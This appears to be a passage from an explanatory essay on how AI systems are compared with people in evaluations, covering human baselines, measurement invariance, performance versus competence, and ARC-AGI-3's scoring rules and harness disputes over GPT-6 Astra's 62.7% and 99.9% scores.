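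These results are good evidence that demands people can recognise in a question also affect AI systems. Success fell as demands rose, although the scale for knowledge of social science separated successes from failures less well than any other, which is consistent with the idea that people and models differ most in their knowledge. But the researchers trained each predictor on the system's own results, so it could learn to ignore a demand that makes questions hard for people but not for the system. ADeLe can therefore make good predictions even when different questions are hard for people and for AI systems. The systems tested were also older ones, up to OpenAI's o1, and the collection contains few good questions at level 5 or above, where stronger systems would need testing.

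### Should AI systems take human tests?

In *Position*, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers should stop using human tests to attribute human traits such as intelligence or personality to AI systems. They compare the practice to attaching a heart-rate monitor to a robot arm, where a reading of zero wouldn't mean that the robot is dead.

Their argument begins with how psychologists choose test questions. Psychologists look for questions on which people's answers vary together in a way that an underlying trait could explain, and they check this on people similar to those who will take the test. Binet and Simon could include repeating digits in their scale because children who were good at it tended to do better on other tasks too. A computer that can repeat a million digits may be unable to do anything else, so that success isn't evidence of high intelligence.

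For scores to have the same meaning in two groups, the test must have *measurement invariance*. This means that solvers with the same level of the trait have the same chances of giving each answer, whichever group they belong to. A simple version of the relationship is:

answer = starting level + loading × trait + random error

A question's loading is how strongly the answer depends on the trait. If the question's starting level differs between groups, it shows the kind of DIF in our quiz. If its loading is lower for AI systems than for people, the question measures the trait less well for AI systems, and if the loading is zero, it doesn't measure the trait for them at all.

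Sühr and colleagues use personality questionnaires to illustrate the problem. People rate statements from 1 to 5, and some statements are scored in reverse, so agreeing with "I am quiet" lowers the extraversion score. A model that answers 4 to every statement gets 4 points for each ordinary one and 2 for each reversed one, so it averages 3 if half are reversed. In one large human sample, the average scores for different traits ranged from 2.89 to 3.66, so the model looks like a typical person even though its answers don't depend on the statements.

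This example applies less to ability tests, because nobody can get a high score on a reasoning test by always giving the same answer. But a system can find the right answers without having the ability the test is meant to measure. *On the Measure of Intelligence* points out that developers can study the problems in a human intelligence test and write solutions directly into a program, much as one researcher did for analogy puzzles in the 1960s. Sühr and colleagues accept that comparing people and AI systems on the same test can be informative, but they object to assuming, without checking, that the score measures the same trait in both.

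One reply is that a score is useful if it predicts what a system will do, whether or not it measures a human trait. ADeLe is probably the best example, although Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues didn't present it as a response to this argument. They don't assume that abilities have the same structure in people and AI systems, and they test their scales by predicting success on new tasks. They repeat the test for each system, which is part of what Sühr and colleagues ask for. Someone choosing a system to check contracts needs to know how often it will succeed, but not whether its "logical reasoning" is the same as a person's.

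Prediction is enough for that decision, but it doesn't justify broader claims about a system's intelligence. In a primary school, shoe size predicts reading ability because older children have bigger feet and read better. But shoe size doesn't measure reading, and it would be useless for comparing adults. Similarly, a high IQ score for an AI system might predict its results on similar puzzles without implying the other things we would expect of a person with that score, so each new use of the score needs its own evidence.

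Sühr and colleagues want researchers to develop tests specifically for AI systems, but such tests would have their own problems. If designers calibrate them on existing AI systems, the results may soon be out of date, because the population of systems changes every few months. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues mention two statistical analyses of language models, one that found three underlying abilities and another that found only one general factor. A test designed only for AI systems would also give no direct comparison with people, which is often the reason for testing.

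## Which people should set the human standard?

When someone says that an AI system performs "at human level", we need to know which humans they mean. A *human baseline* is the measured performance of a stated group of people on the tasks given to an AI system. The group might be one games tester, a few hundred students or the best player in the world. Research on Atari games shows how much this choice can change a score.

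Atari games count points in very different ways, so if we averaged raw scores, the games with the biggest numbers would decide the result. Researchers instead calculate a *human-normalized score* for each game:

human-normalized score = (agent − random play) ÷ (human − random play)

One measure scores random play as 0% and the human's play as 100%. According to *GDI* (2021), it became one of the field's most widely used measures after researchers applied it in 2015 to DQN, a program that learned to play dozens of Atari games from screen images.

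Suppose random play in a game earns 100 points, a human tester earns 1,100, the world record is 10,100 and an agent earns 2,100. After subtracting the random score from each, the agent earns 200% of the tester's points (2,000 ÷ 1,000) but 20% of the record (2,000 ÷ 10,000). A journalist who saw only the 200% might well report superhuman play.

### Testers and record-holders

In *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019) regarded the usual human baseline as a beginner's, and replaced it with the world record in each of the 58 games that had one. On the usual scale, the median record was about 4,400%. Rainbow, one of the best agents of the time, had a median of about 200% on that scale, but only 4.2% when the same published results were measured against the records. Toromanoff and colleagues' own improved agent, tested under stricter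 rules, beat the record in four games, but in half of the games it covered no more than about 3% of the distance from random play to the record.

By the time of *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021), agents had beaten the usual human baseline in all 57 games of the standard set. The review still described them as far from superhuman, and it also proposed using world records as the baseline.

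Toromanoff and colleagues described the records as more representative of the human level. Records are the right comparison for a claim that no human plays better, but they don't represent people in general. A record is the best result among everyone who has tried, so it also depends on how many people tried. If players' abilities follow a bell curve, the best of 100 players will typically be about 2.5 standard deviations above average, and the best of a million about 4.9. The record for a popular game is therefore a higher standard than the record for an obscure one, even if ordinary players find the two games equally hard.

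The baseline can't change which agent is ahead within a single game, just as a shared expected ability can't in Hochberg's relative index, but it can change the order when scores are averaged over several games. Suppose random play scores zero in two games. The tester scores 10 in the first and 100 in the second, and the records are 1,000 and 200. Agent X scores 50 in both games, while agent Y scores 20 in the first and 150 in the second. X has the higher average when scores are divided by the tester's (2.75 to 1.75), but Y does when they are divided by the records (0.385 to 0.15).

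| | Agent X | Agent Y |
|---|---|---|
| First game, against the tester | 500% | 200% |
| Second game, against the tester | 50% | 150% |
| Average against the tester | 275% | 175% |
| First game, against the record | 5% | 2% |
| Second game, against the record | 25% | 75% |
| Average against the record | 15% | 38.5% |

X has the higher average when scores are measured against the tester, but Y does when they are measured against the records. The tester played the first game badly, so both agents' percentages in that game are inflated and it dominates the average. Toromanoff and colleagues preferred the median because a few extreme games can distort an average. The choice of people can affect which AI system looks better, as well as how impressive all of them look.

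### An educated adult

Most claims about general intelligence concern people more ordinary than record-holders. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) usually means an AI system with roughly the full range of human mental abilities. Two recent proposals for measuring progress towards AGI use educated adults as the human standard, but they calculate scores differently.

Google DeepMind's proposal, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), divides cognition into ten faculties, such as memory, reasoning and social cognition, and would give people and AI systems the same tasks for each. The human baseline is a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, equivalent to finishing high school in the United States. Burnell and colleagues want a wide sample to reflect the full range of human ability, but they exclude children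 and less educated adults because real-world tasks often require knowledge and abilities that develop fully only in adulthood, usually with the help of formal education.

Under the proposal, a system's score for each faculty would be the percentage of the sample it outperforms. If 1,000 adults take the memory tasks and a system does better than 620 of them, it is at the 62nd percentile for memory. The ten percentiles make up the system's cognitive profile. The published profiles are of hypothetical systems, so the proposal is still only a plan for measurement.

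A system above the median on all ten faculties would, they write, "match the cognitive capabilities of at least 50% of the human sample". This is true of each faculty separately, but the half of the sample it matches differs from one faculty to the next. If the ten faculties were unrelated, only 1 person in 1,024 would be above the median on all of them. Human abilities tend to go together. But even if scores followed a bell curve and every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5, only 1 person in 11 would be above the median on all ten, and another 1 in 11 would be below it on all ten. In that case, a system just above the median on all ten would be a better all-rounder than most people, but it would beat only about 9% of them on every faculty.

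The highest profile Burnell and colleagues describe is the 99th percentile on all ten faculties. A small sample can't test this reliably, because there is a 37% chance that 100 randomly chosen adults will include nobody from the top 1%. They warn that even a highly representative sample probably won't capture the full scope of human ability, and that a result at this level would need further scrutiny.

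In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define AGI as an AI that can match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of "a well-educated adult". They base their tests on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human abilities that psychologists developed from a century of test results. Each of ten broad abilities contributes up to 10 percentage points to an AGI score. In October 2025, they gave GPT-4 a score of 27% and GPT-5 a score of 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but none for storing new long-term memories.

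Hendrycks and colleagues chose an individual as the standard because they wanted to measure human-level AI. Nobody has the combined knowledge of all well-educated people, so they thought a system that met a standard requiring all of it would be superhuman. They also wanted to keep intelligence separate from economic value, since a product can earn billions without being generally intelligent.

Hendrycks and colleagues' score is a share of the available points, so GPT-5's 57% doesn't mean that it outperformed 57% of educated adults. They explain that 100% stands for a "highly proficient" person who has mastered everything they test, not for someone with a college degree. That is a much higher standard than the phrase "a well-educated adult" suggests. Their sample questions include the molecular shape of sulfur tetrafluoride and the role of Iran's Guardian Council, and a graduate in one field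 could easily miss a question from another.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a paper on how to judge claims that AGI has arrived, rates this definition highly for specifying its reference group precisely. The label is more precise than "human", but it doesn't show how many educated adults would score 100%, or even 57%. Burnell and colleagues list the definition among earlier efforts that lack robust comparisons with human performance. Giving all the tests to a few hundred graduates would largely answer this criticism.

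### Experts in a field

An educated adult is a poor standard for work that takes years of training. Most adults would score little better than chance on a multiple-choice test of graduate-level chemistry, so a system could beat nearly all of them and still be useless to a chemist. Evaluators therefore often use professionals, as METR did when it timed contractors on its software tasks. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) compares experts with models on GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions. Domain experts average about 70%, and leading models had already reached 85–88% at the time.

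An average over experts may not describe any single expert. Suppose a test has equal numbers of questions on physics, chemistry and biology, and one specialist from each field scores 80% in their own subject and 35% in each of the other two. If the specialists answer only the questions in their own fields, the expert baseline is 80%. If each takes the whole test, they average 50%. A system that scores 65% in every subject is worse than the specialist in each field but better than any of the three across the whole test. The 80% baseline is appropriate if the system would replace a team of specialists, and the 50% baseline if it would replace one person who has to cover all three subjects.

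"Expert" also covers a wide range of people. A baseline from five volunteers with chemistry degrees is very different from one set by fifty professionals who use the relevant technique every week. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations of AI models, asks developers to state the number of participants, their qualifications and how they were recruited. If there is no human baseline, it asks developers to explain why one would be inappropriate or infeasible.

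Researchers often choose people who are easy to recruit. A 2025 review of human baselines by Kevin Wei and colleagues found widespread problems. Romero and colleagues summarise these as small or convenient samples, different test questions for people and models, and missing estimates of uncertainty. A baseline from 20 graduate students at one university is weak evidence about humans in general, though it may be accurate for those students.

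### Everyone in the world

Romero and colleagues try to avoid choosing a group by using the whole world population. They start from ADeLe's 18 scales of demand and use a formula to tie each level to the share of people who succeed:

level = −log_B (share of the world population that succeeds)

B is the base of the logarithm. Each extra level makes success B times rarer, so a level means very little unless we know its base. In base 10, a question that 10% of people can answer is at level 1, a 1% question is at level 2, and a 0.1% question is at level 3. In base 3, the 1% question is at about level 4.2, because 3 to the power of 4.2 is about 100.

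In base 2, the level would be a number of bits, about 6.6 for the 1% question. The formula is then the same as Yudkowsky's for optimization power, except that the default is a random person instead of a random outcome. It also has the same weakness, because it measures how rare something is, which is different from how hard it is. An eight-year-old in Athens can easily understand a simple sentence in Greek, but only about 1 person in 600 speaks the language, so the task is at about level 2.8 in base 10, well above many exam questions.

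Romero and colleagues acknowledge that including everyone, even babies and people with severe cognitive decline, could make "human level" easier to reach. For hard questions, though, this changes the levels only slightly. If 10% of people aged 15 and over can answer a question and the quarter of humanity under 15 can't, the share of all people who can is 7.5%, and the level rises only from 1 to about 1.12. Averages and percentiles can change much more. A system that only matches the typical adult would be well above the median if we counted every infant.

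Nobody has tested a random sample of humanity, so Romero and colleagues started with results from five existing tests. They used only questions that make sense without pictures.

| Test | People who took it | Questions used |
|---|---|---|
| PISA 2009 | 15-year-olds in 57 countries | 64 |
| TIMSS 2003 and 2011 | School pupils aged about 9–10 and 13–14 | 300 |
| ICAR | Mainly students, most of them in the United States | 25 |
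| UK Biobank | UK adults aged 40–69 | 13 |
| ReliabilityBench | 189 residents of the US and UK | 401 |

Language models then estimated how the rest of the world would do. In one PISA question, pupils must work out how fast Bernard walks from the length of his pace, 0.80 metres, and a formula that relates a man's steps per minute to his pace length. In the PISA sample, 19% of pupils got it right. The prompt contains a description of those pupils, the question and the 19% figure, with instructions to estimate what percentage of the world population would succeed under similar exam conditions, considering schooling, forgetting, health and ageing. If the model answers 8%, the question moves from level 0.7 for the pupils to level 1.1 for the world on the base-10 logarithmic scale.

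### Can language models estimate the human standard?

Nobody knows the true world percentages, so Romero and colleagues tested the method on a smaller problem. They gave five models the success rate of one subgroup, such as women, younger people or pupils from one country, and asked for the success rate of everyone given the question. On ICAR, the average errors were 3 to 4.3 percentage points, and the estimates' correlations with the real results were 0.92 to 0.98. The average errors were 8.7 to 11.2 points on PISA and 12.1 to 16.4 points on TIMSS, where the correlations were 0.53 to 0.71.

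We can check whether the language model helps by assuming instead that the whole sample does exactly as well as the subgroup. On ICAR, this assumption gives an average error of 6.8 points, and the best model cut that by more than half. On TIMSS, it gives an average error of 12.9 points and a correlation of 0.83. Only two of the five models had a smaller error, and none had as high a correlation, so asking a language model seems to have made the order of difficulty less accurate on TIMSS, where the pupils came from many different countries. The comparison is rough, because the figures without a model are averages over separate groups.

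The models also did much worse for some countries than for others. The correlation was about 0.59 in one cluster (including the United States, England and Australia) but about 0.02 in another (including Singapore, South Korea, Finland, Egypt and Indonesia), where the estimates contained almost no information about which questions were harder. Romero and colleagues argue that these failures reflect cultural distance rather than chance. They may be right about the cause, but such poor results are a serious problem for a method meant to represent the whole world, since most people live outside Western and English-speaking countries.

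Going from a test sample to all of humanity is also a bigger step than going from a subgroup to the sample that contains it. When the models made world estimates for the ICAR questions, DeepSeek v3.1's differed from the sample's actual results by about 17 points on average, and Grok 3's by about 34. Some difference is reasonable, because the sample consisted mostly of students. But given those gaps, the two models' estimates must differ from each other by at least about 17 points on average, so replacing DeepSeek with Grok would change the "human" standard considerably.

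The last step uses the estimates to find a base for each scale. For knowledge, for example, Romero and colleagues selected the questions where no other demand was higher than knowledge. They averaged the estimated difficulty at each ADeLe level and fitted a straight line. The base is 10 raised to the power of the slope, so a slope of 1 would mean that each additional level makes success ten times rarer, as ADeLe originally assumed.

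The resulting bases were about 32 for volume (how long a task takes), 17 for attention, 6.7 for metacognition, 5.1 for knowledge and 1.7 for quantitative reasoning. Going up three levels therefore makes success about 130 times rarer in knowledge but only about 5 times rarer in quantitative reasoning. A system at level 4 on both scales would be much more unusual among people for its knowledge than for its quantitative reasoning. Romero and colleagues conclude that current AI systems are further ahead of people in knowledge than in other abilities.

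That conclusion is plausible, but the exact bases are fragile. Each line goes through at most five averages, and few questions are at the highest levels. On the scale for understanding other minds, the line slopes the wrong way, which would mean that people find more demanding questions easier. Romero and colleagues attribute this to a lack of examples.

They also reply to the charge that their method is circular. They point out that we could define a unit of length as the average human foot and then use it to measure both feet and tables. This is a good answer to the objection that we can't measure people on a scale based on people. But the method is also circular in another way, because language models estimate the human results and rate the questions' demands, and the finished scale then measures language models. The foot analogy doesn't address this problem, since tables play no part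 in setting the unit of length.

A model may misjudge what is hard for people in ways that affect its own score. If half of humanity can solve a spatial puzzle but the model estimates 5%, the puzzle moves from level 0.3 to level 1.3. An AI system that solves it then gets credit for an ability found in 1 person in 20, although half of humanity can do the same. Errors in the other direction make AI systems look worse, and these may be common, given the studies that found models underestimating how hard questions are for people. Romero and colleagues sometimes describe the steep scale for volume as a barrier for a transformer, the type of model behind most language models, although the calculation is meant to describe people.

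The method still has some value despite this circularity, because human results can correct the models wherever such results exist. The ICAR figures show that these corrections may sometimes be small. A harder test would withhold the results of an entire country or age group and have the models predict them from the results of the others. The estimates are least trustworthy for populations that no test has covered, where the method relies most on the models.

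### Standards that move

Even a perfect sample goes out of date, because average performance changes over time. In many countries, performance on IQ tests rose over the twentieth century, a trend known as the *Flynn effect*. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (Chen, 2026) puts the rise at 5 to 25 points per generation. Test makers have to keep recalculating the norms to hold the average score at 100.

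Suppose that when a test's makers first set its norms, the average raw score was 50, with a standard deviation of 10. Someone with a raw score of 50 had an IQ of 100. A generation later, the average is 56 and the standard deviation is still 10, so the same raw score gives an IQ of 100 + 15 × (50 − 56) ÷ 10 = 91. An AI model that gave the same answers both times, for a raw score of 50, would drop nine IQ points because of the new norms.

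Many researchers doubt that people became more intelligent nearly this fast. Chen takes the effect as evidence that IQ scores don't fully capture what we ordinarily mean by intelligence. Either way, a human baseline needs a date as well as a description of the people. Romero and colleagues use PISA results from 2009 and TIMSS results from 2003 and 2011, but ask language models for the success rate of the world population in 2025. The models therefore have to allow for more than a decade of change as well as for differences between countries and ages. World records also change, but they only improve, so the score of an unchanged Atari agent relative to them can only fall.

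### Should people set the standard at all?

Chen would prefer a definition of intelligence that doesn't depend on humans. He argues that human norms can hide important differences between AI systems. A rise in IQ from 50 to 55 looks minor on the human scale, but it might be a major advance for an AI system if ability is distributed differently among AI systems. Like Sühr and colleagues, he doubts that we can learn as much about an AI system from a high score on a human test as we can about a person. He considers a separate IQ test with norms based on AI systems, but objects that "an IQ of 130" would then mean two different things.

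He proposes instead to define intelligence as the ability to predict the future accurately and to benefit from those predictions. To test it, he would put people and AI systems in the same simulated environment. A laundry robot, for instance, would have to say when to hang the clothes out and when to bring them in. Evaluators could check its weather predictions and measure how wet the clothes were at the end.

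Chen's definition leaves people out, but the score still needs a reference. If it rains one day in ten, always predicting dry weather is right 90% of the time, so we'd have to compare a robot's accuracy with that simple rule's before calling the robot intelligent. The benefit also depends on what the subject wants. Chen accepts this and suggests giving everyone in the simulation the same aim, but the designer then has to choose both the aim and the environment. He also concludes that current AI agents aren't intelligent because they can't predict spontaneously or don't act for their own benefit. He offers no measurements to support this, and the claim about prediction is hard to reconcile with agents completing software tasks that take people many hours.

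A human reference has practical advantages over a more general definition. Employers and governments want to know when AI systems can do work that people do now, and they can learn that much more directly by comparing the systems with people than by scoring them on prediction. People also have a rough idea of what other people can do, so "as good as a typical nurse at this task" is meaningful even to someone who has never heard of a benchmark. Human norms also drift far more slowly than norms based on AI models, which Romero and colleagues reject because of their drift.

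Romero and colleagues compare their reference population to the metre or the degree Celsius, and argue that the choice of unit matters less than placing everyone on the same scale. That is true when comparing two systems on a single scale or checking whether a system has improved. But a claim that a system has reached "human level" depends on the reference population, because a system that matches the average adult may still fall short of a specialist and far short of a record-holder.

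The human scale also has an upper limit. With about 8 billion people, a goal that exactly one person can achieve is at level 9.9 in base 10. If nobody can achieve a goal, the share is zero and the formula gives no level, so it can't rank two such goals even if one is far harder. To rank them, we would need a measure of difficulty that doesn't count human successes, such as the program lengths in Hernández-Orallo's C-test or the results of other AI systems.

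## What must be equal when people and AI systems are compared?

Even with the right people as the standard, a comparison can mislead if they and the AI system take the test under different conditions. A pupil who fails a history exam in a language she barely reads may know plenty of history. The exam measured her *performance* (what she did on the day) but not her *competence* (what she could have done under suitable conditions). The psychologist Chaz Firestone argued in *Performance vs. Competence in Human–Machine Comparisons* (2020) that researchers comparing people with machines often neglect this distinction, and so mistake a difference in behaviour for a difference in ability.

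One of his cases concerns image classifiers, which are AI systems that name the object in a picture. They sometimes label a meaningless pattern with great confidence, for example by calling a set of yellow and black stripes a school bus. A person can give any answer and would just say "stripes", while the classifier has to pick from a fixed list of labels. To put people in a similar position, Zhenglong Zhou and Firestone showed them such pictures with two labels, the classifier's and a random alternative, and asked which one the classifier had chosen. People picked the right label about three quarters of the time, compared with half the time for guessing. Part of the apparent difference between how people and classifiers see therefore came from the answers each was allowed to give. A real difference may remain, because choosing between two labels is much easier than choosing from a long list.

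People and AI systems may also get unequal preparation for a test. One study found that people were more reliable than language models at matching verbs to nouns in nested sentences such as "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are heavy", where "holds" must agree with "man" and "are" with "keys" despite the nouns in between. Andrew Lampinen, a researcher at Google DeepMind, noticed that the people had received instructions and practice, whereas the models had received neither. In *Can Language Models Handle Recursively Nested Grammatical Structures?* (2024), he put a few example sentences before each test sentence, which was still much less preparation than the people had been given. Large models then did better than the people, even on sentences nested more deeply than any the people had been tested on.

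### Two opposite biases

Lampinen also reanalysed the human results and found that people may have done no better than chance on the hardest sentences at the start of the experiment. The original study had therefore compared untrained models with people whose skill came partly from the training. The philosopher Cameron Buckner calls this kind of mistake *anthropofabulation*, which means judging another species or a machine against an inflated idea of what people can do. For example, we notice when a chatbot makes a mistake in a long sum but forget that most people would want a calculator for it.

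The opposite bias is to assume that a machine succeeded by using the ability a person would have used. When a person solves an unfamiliar puzzle, we usually infer that they worked out the rule, but an AI system may have been trained on thousands of similar puzzles. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation's paper on its benchmark of the same name, gives an example from the older grid puzzles. The foundation showed Gemini 3 Deep Think the grids as plain numbers, without mentioning the benchmark or saying which number stood for which colour. The model still used the benchmark's correct colours in its reasoning. It had presumably learned them from data about these puzzles, so its success is weaker evidence that it can handle new problems than a newcomer's success would be.

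Matching the conditions reduces both biases, but people and AI systems differ in so many ways that someone has to decide which differences matter. The foundation's newest benchmark shows how much the comparison can depend on that decision.

### Counting actions in ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 consists of 135 short games. The player sees a grid of coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell, but nobody explains the rules or the goal. Each game has several levels, and the later ones combine ideas from the earlier ones. To score well, the player has to learn the game in few actions. Only moves that affect the game count as actions, so thinking and using tools don't count, however long they take.

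The score for a level compares the AI system's number of actions with a human baseline:

level score = (human baseline ÷ AI system's actions)²

If the baseline is 10 actions and the system needs 20, it scores 25%. If it needs 100, it scores 1%. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that the squaring penalizes unguided exploration especially heavily. The foundation chose squaring because a system that needed twice as many actions as a person would otherwise score 50%, which it considered too generous. It also stops a run once the system has used five times the human number of actions on a level. At that point the system could earn at most 4% for the level, but stopping can also keep it from reaching the next one.

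Each level is weighted by its number, so later levels count more. In a game with five levels, a system that matches the baseline on the first three and fails the other two scores (1 + 2 + 3) ÷ (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5) = 40%. The final result is the average over all games.

### Which human result?

At the launch in March 2026, the baseline for each level was the second-lowest number of actions among the people who tried the game. In April, the foundation replaced it with the median among those who completed the level. Suppose five people finish a level in 20, 25, 40, 50 and 80 actions. The old baseline is 25 and the new one is 40. An AI system that takes 50 actions would score 25% under the old rule and 64% under the new one.

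ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives luck as the reason for the change. In at least one game, an early choice could make the lowest possible number of actions unreachable, so the second-best player might have chosen well by chance. The same revision raised the maximum score for a level from 100% to 115%. Before that, a player who far exceeded the baseline on every level but one would still finish below 100%, because the strong levels could not make up for the weak one.

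When levels were capped at 100%, a player who earned 90% on the last level of a five-level game and the maximum on the other four scored 96.7%. If the player earns 115% on those four instead, the surplus more than covers the shortfall. A score of 100% therefore no longer shows that a player matched or beat the baseline on every level, although ARC Prize still describes it that way. The size of the cap is unclear. The *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (ARC Prize, 2026) gives it as 1.15 times the human baseline. If the limit applies before the squaring, as it did in the original formula, a level can earn up to 132%.

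The foundation reported that the revision raised scores by only about half a percentage point. AI systems were completing very few levels at the time, and a more lenient baseline doesn't raise the score for an unfinished level. The same change could raise scores much more for a system that finishes most levels but takes more actions than people do, as in the 50-action example.

Under either rule, the baseline comes only from people who succeeded. The foundation says that people can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two people, usually out of about ten, solved each one. In its published results for the 25 public games, 145 of 342 attempts (42%) succeeded. All ten players solved one game, but only 2 of 14 solved another. The foundation designed the public games to be easier than the private ones it uses for official scores, so a typical person would probably fall well short of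 100%.

The rule of two successes is also lenient. If only a fifth of people can solve a game, there is a 62% chance that at least two out of ten random testers will solve it. The foundation tried 414 candidate games on people, then revised or dropped the ones that didn't pass. In *momom2's Shortform*, a forum user calls the contrast between 100% for people and under 1% for AI "basically p-hacking", which means choosing the analysis to get a striking result. This is too harsh, because the foundation set out to collect games that people can solve and published its selection rule. But the criticism is right that the 100% reflects how the games were selected and doesn't measure how well people usually do. The foundation could fix this by scoring each tester with the formula it uses for AI systems and publishing the average.

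### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

When ARC-AGI-3 launched, the best AI system scored 0.37%. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 62.7% and 99.9% for a single model. The two scores came from different *harnesses*, the software that supplies a model's tools, memory and instructions during a test.

The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface. Between actions, the model keeps only the notes that it chooses to write in its visible reply. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI built for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one action to the next and condenses long conversations so that they still fit in its memory. The foundation ran Astra on both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort:

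| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Reasoning effort made a large difference on the Standard harness but hardly any on the Provider Adapter harness. With effort set to none, Astra still scored 34 points more on the Provider Adapter harness than at maximum effort on the Standard one. The better results also cost less, with the 99.9% run costing $18,817 and the 62.7% run $26,098.

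ARC Prize treats the two scores as measures of different things. The Standard harness shows how models from different companies compare under the same conditions, and the foundation believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games that way. The Provider Adapter harness shows what a model can do with the features its developer designed for it. At maximum effort on that harness, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The foundation accepts this as human parity by its measure of efficiency, but says it is "not claiming that it is AGI", because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, and the real world often has neither.

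OpenAI had argued for the second kind of test before Astra's release. Its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8% on the official harness, which discarded the model's reasoning after every action. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* reported far better results when the model could keep its reasoning and condense old context, and pointed out that commercial developers adapt their harnesses to each model. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, OpenAI holds that a benchmark always measures the technical setup along with the model. ARC Prize replied that it avoids provider-specific settings to keep the comparison fair. The two sides also disagreed about whether the official test had used an older interface that lacked features a competitor's interface already had, which would mean that the conditions were not quite equal.

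OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, presented Astra's 99.9% as the top of the scale. Many reports then compared it with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that TNW's own coverage did this too, and explains that the fair comparison is between Astra's 62.7% and Sol's 7.8%, since both come from the standard harness. That is still an eightfold increase within a few months.

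The 99.9% score is probably better for comparing Astra with people. A person doesn't forget their train of thought after every key press, so a test that deletes a model's reasoning adds a handicap that no human tester had. The Standard harness lets models keep written notes, and the testers had no scratch pad, but notes seem to have been a poor substitute for the deleted reasoning. In Firestone's terms, the Standard harness measured Astra's performance under a constraint, and the other harness came closer to measuring its competence. The 62.7% score is more useful for ranking models from different companies, however, because a gap between two models in two custom harnesses might come from either the models or the harnesses.

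Not every harness is acceptable. In early tests for *ARC-AGI-3*, researchers built harnesses with a few public games in mind. One harness, from Duke University, raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game and left it at 0% on another. If a harness contains hints about a particular game, some of the credit for the score belongs to the people who wrote the hints. Keeping a model's reasoning between actions is different because it gives no information about any game and would help with almost any long task.

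Other companies have since caught up. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 97.46% in October 2026, then Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 100% in November. We need to know the harness for each to compare these scores with Astra's. The gaps between these scores also mean little, because the scoring gives limited credit for beating the human baseline. A system that needs 13% fewer actions than the median person reaches the 1.15 cap, so one that needs half as many actions scores no higher. Smaller models are still easy to tell apart from the leaders, with Claude Haiku 5.5 at 2.82% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 5.81%.

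### Putting the tool in the denominator

Instead of forbidding tools, we could allow them and adjust the score. In his Theory of Intelligences, Hochberg argues that technology, society and other outside support, which he calls *proxies*, are essential to a general theory of intelligence. They can improve what a system already does or open up goals that it couldn't otherwise attempt. He includes such aids in his relative index by adding a term to the expected ability in the denominator:

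relative index with an aid = C × I ÷ (aid + Q)

Suppose a translator works on a goal with a complexity (C) of 100 bits and has an expected ability (Q) of 50 bits. Without help, she gains 50 bits, so her information index (I) is 0.5 and she scores 100 × 0.5 ÷ 50 = 1.0. With a dictionary program, she gains 80 bits, so I rises to 0.8. If the program counts as 50 bits of aid, her score falls to 100 × 0.8 ÷ (50 + 50) = 0.8.

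Her score falls even though she achieves more. This drop makes sense if we want to measure how well she used her resources, because the program raised what we expected of her by 50 bits and what she achieved by only 30. But the lower score would be a bad reason to take the program away, since her employer wants the 80 bits she achieves with it.

The result also depends on how many bits we assign to the aid. If we count the program as 30 bits, she scores 80 ÷ 80 = 1.0, as she did without it. If we ignore it, she scores 1.6. Adding a fixed amount also assumes that a tool helps everyone equally, but a dictionary is of little use to someone who can't read its alphabet. The benefit can vary even for a single model. Moving from the Standard harness to the Provider Adapter harness raised Astra's score by 45 points at high reasoning effort and by about 80 at low effort. These scores are percentages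 of a human baseline, not bits, but such variation would make a single figure for the harness hard to defend.

### Testing the whole system

In Google DeepMind's proposal for measuring progress towards AGI, Burnell and colleagues avoid this calculation because they prefer to test an AI system as a whole, including its built-in tools. Developers often don't disclose how a system works inside, and its parts may be impossible to separate. Even if evaluators could isolate the model, the result wouldn't show how the system performs in use. Burnell and colleagues add that the human brain also consists of connected systems, and nobody tries to test a person without some of them.

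Burnell and colleagues then raise an objection to their own view. If the whole system gets the credit, a model becomes more intelligent whenever someone improves its harness, which is like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator. Tools can also change what a test measures. A history quiz is meant to test memory, but a system with internet access can look up the answers, so its score measures how well it searches. Burnell and colleagues leave this to be decided for each test, but insist that people in the comparison should at least have the same tools, instructions and answer format.

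Giving people the same tools as an AI system makes the comparison fairer but changes what the test measures. If everyone can search the internet, the history quiz compares how well they search instead of how much they remember. A newspaper that wants to replace a fact-checker with an AI system should run that comparison, while a psychologist interested in memory should remove the search engine from both sides. The calculator objection therefore matters most for claims about intelligence. For claims about who can do a job, testing the whole system is clearly right, as long as the people can use whatever they would normally use at work.

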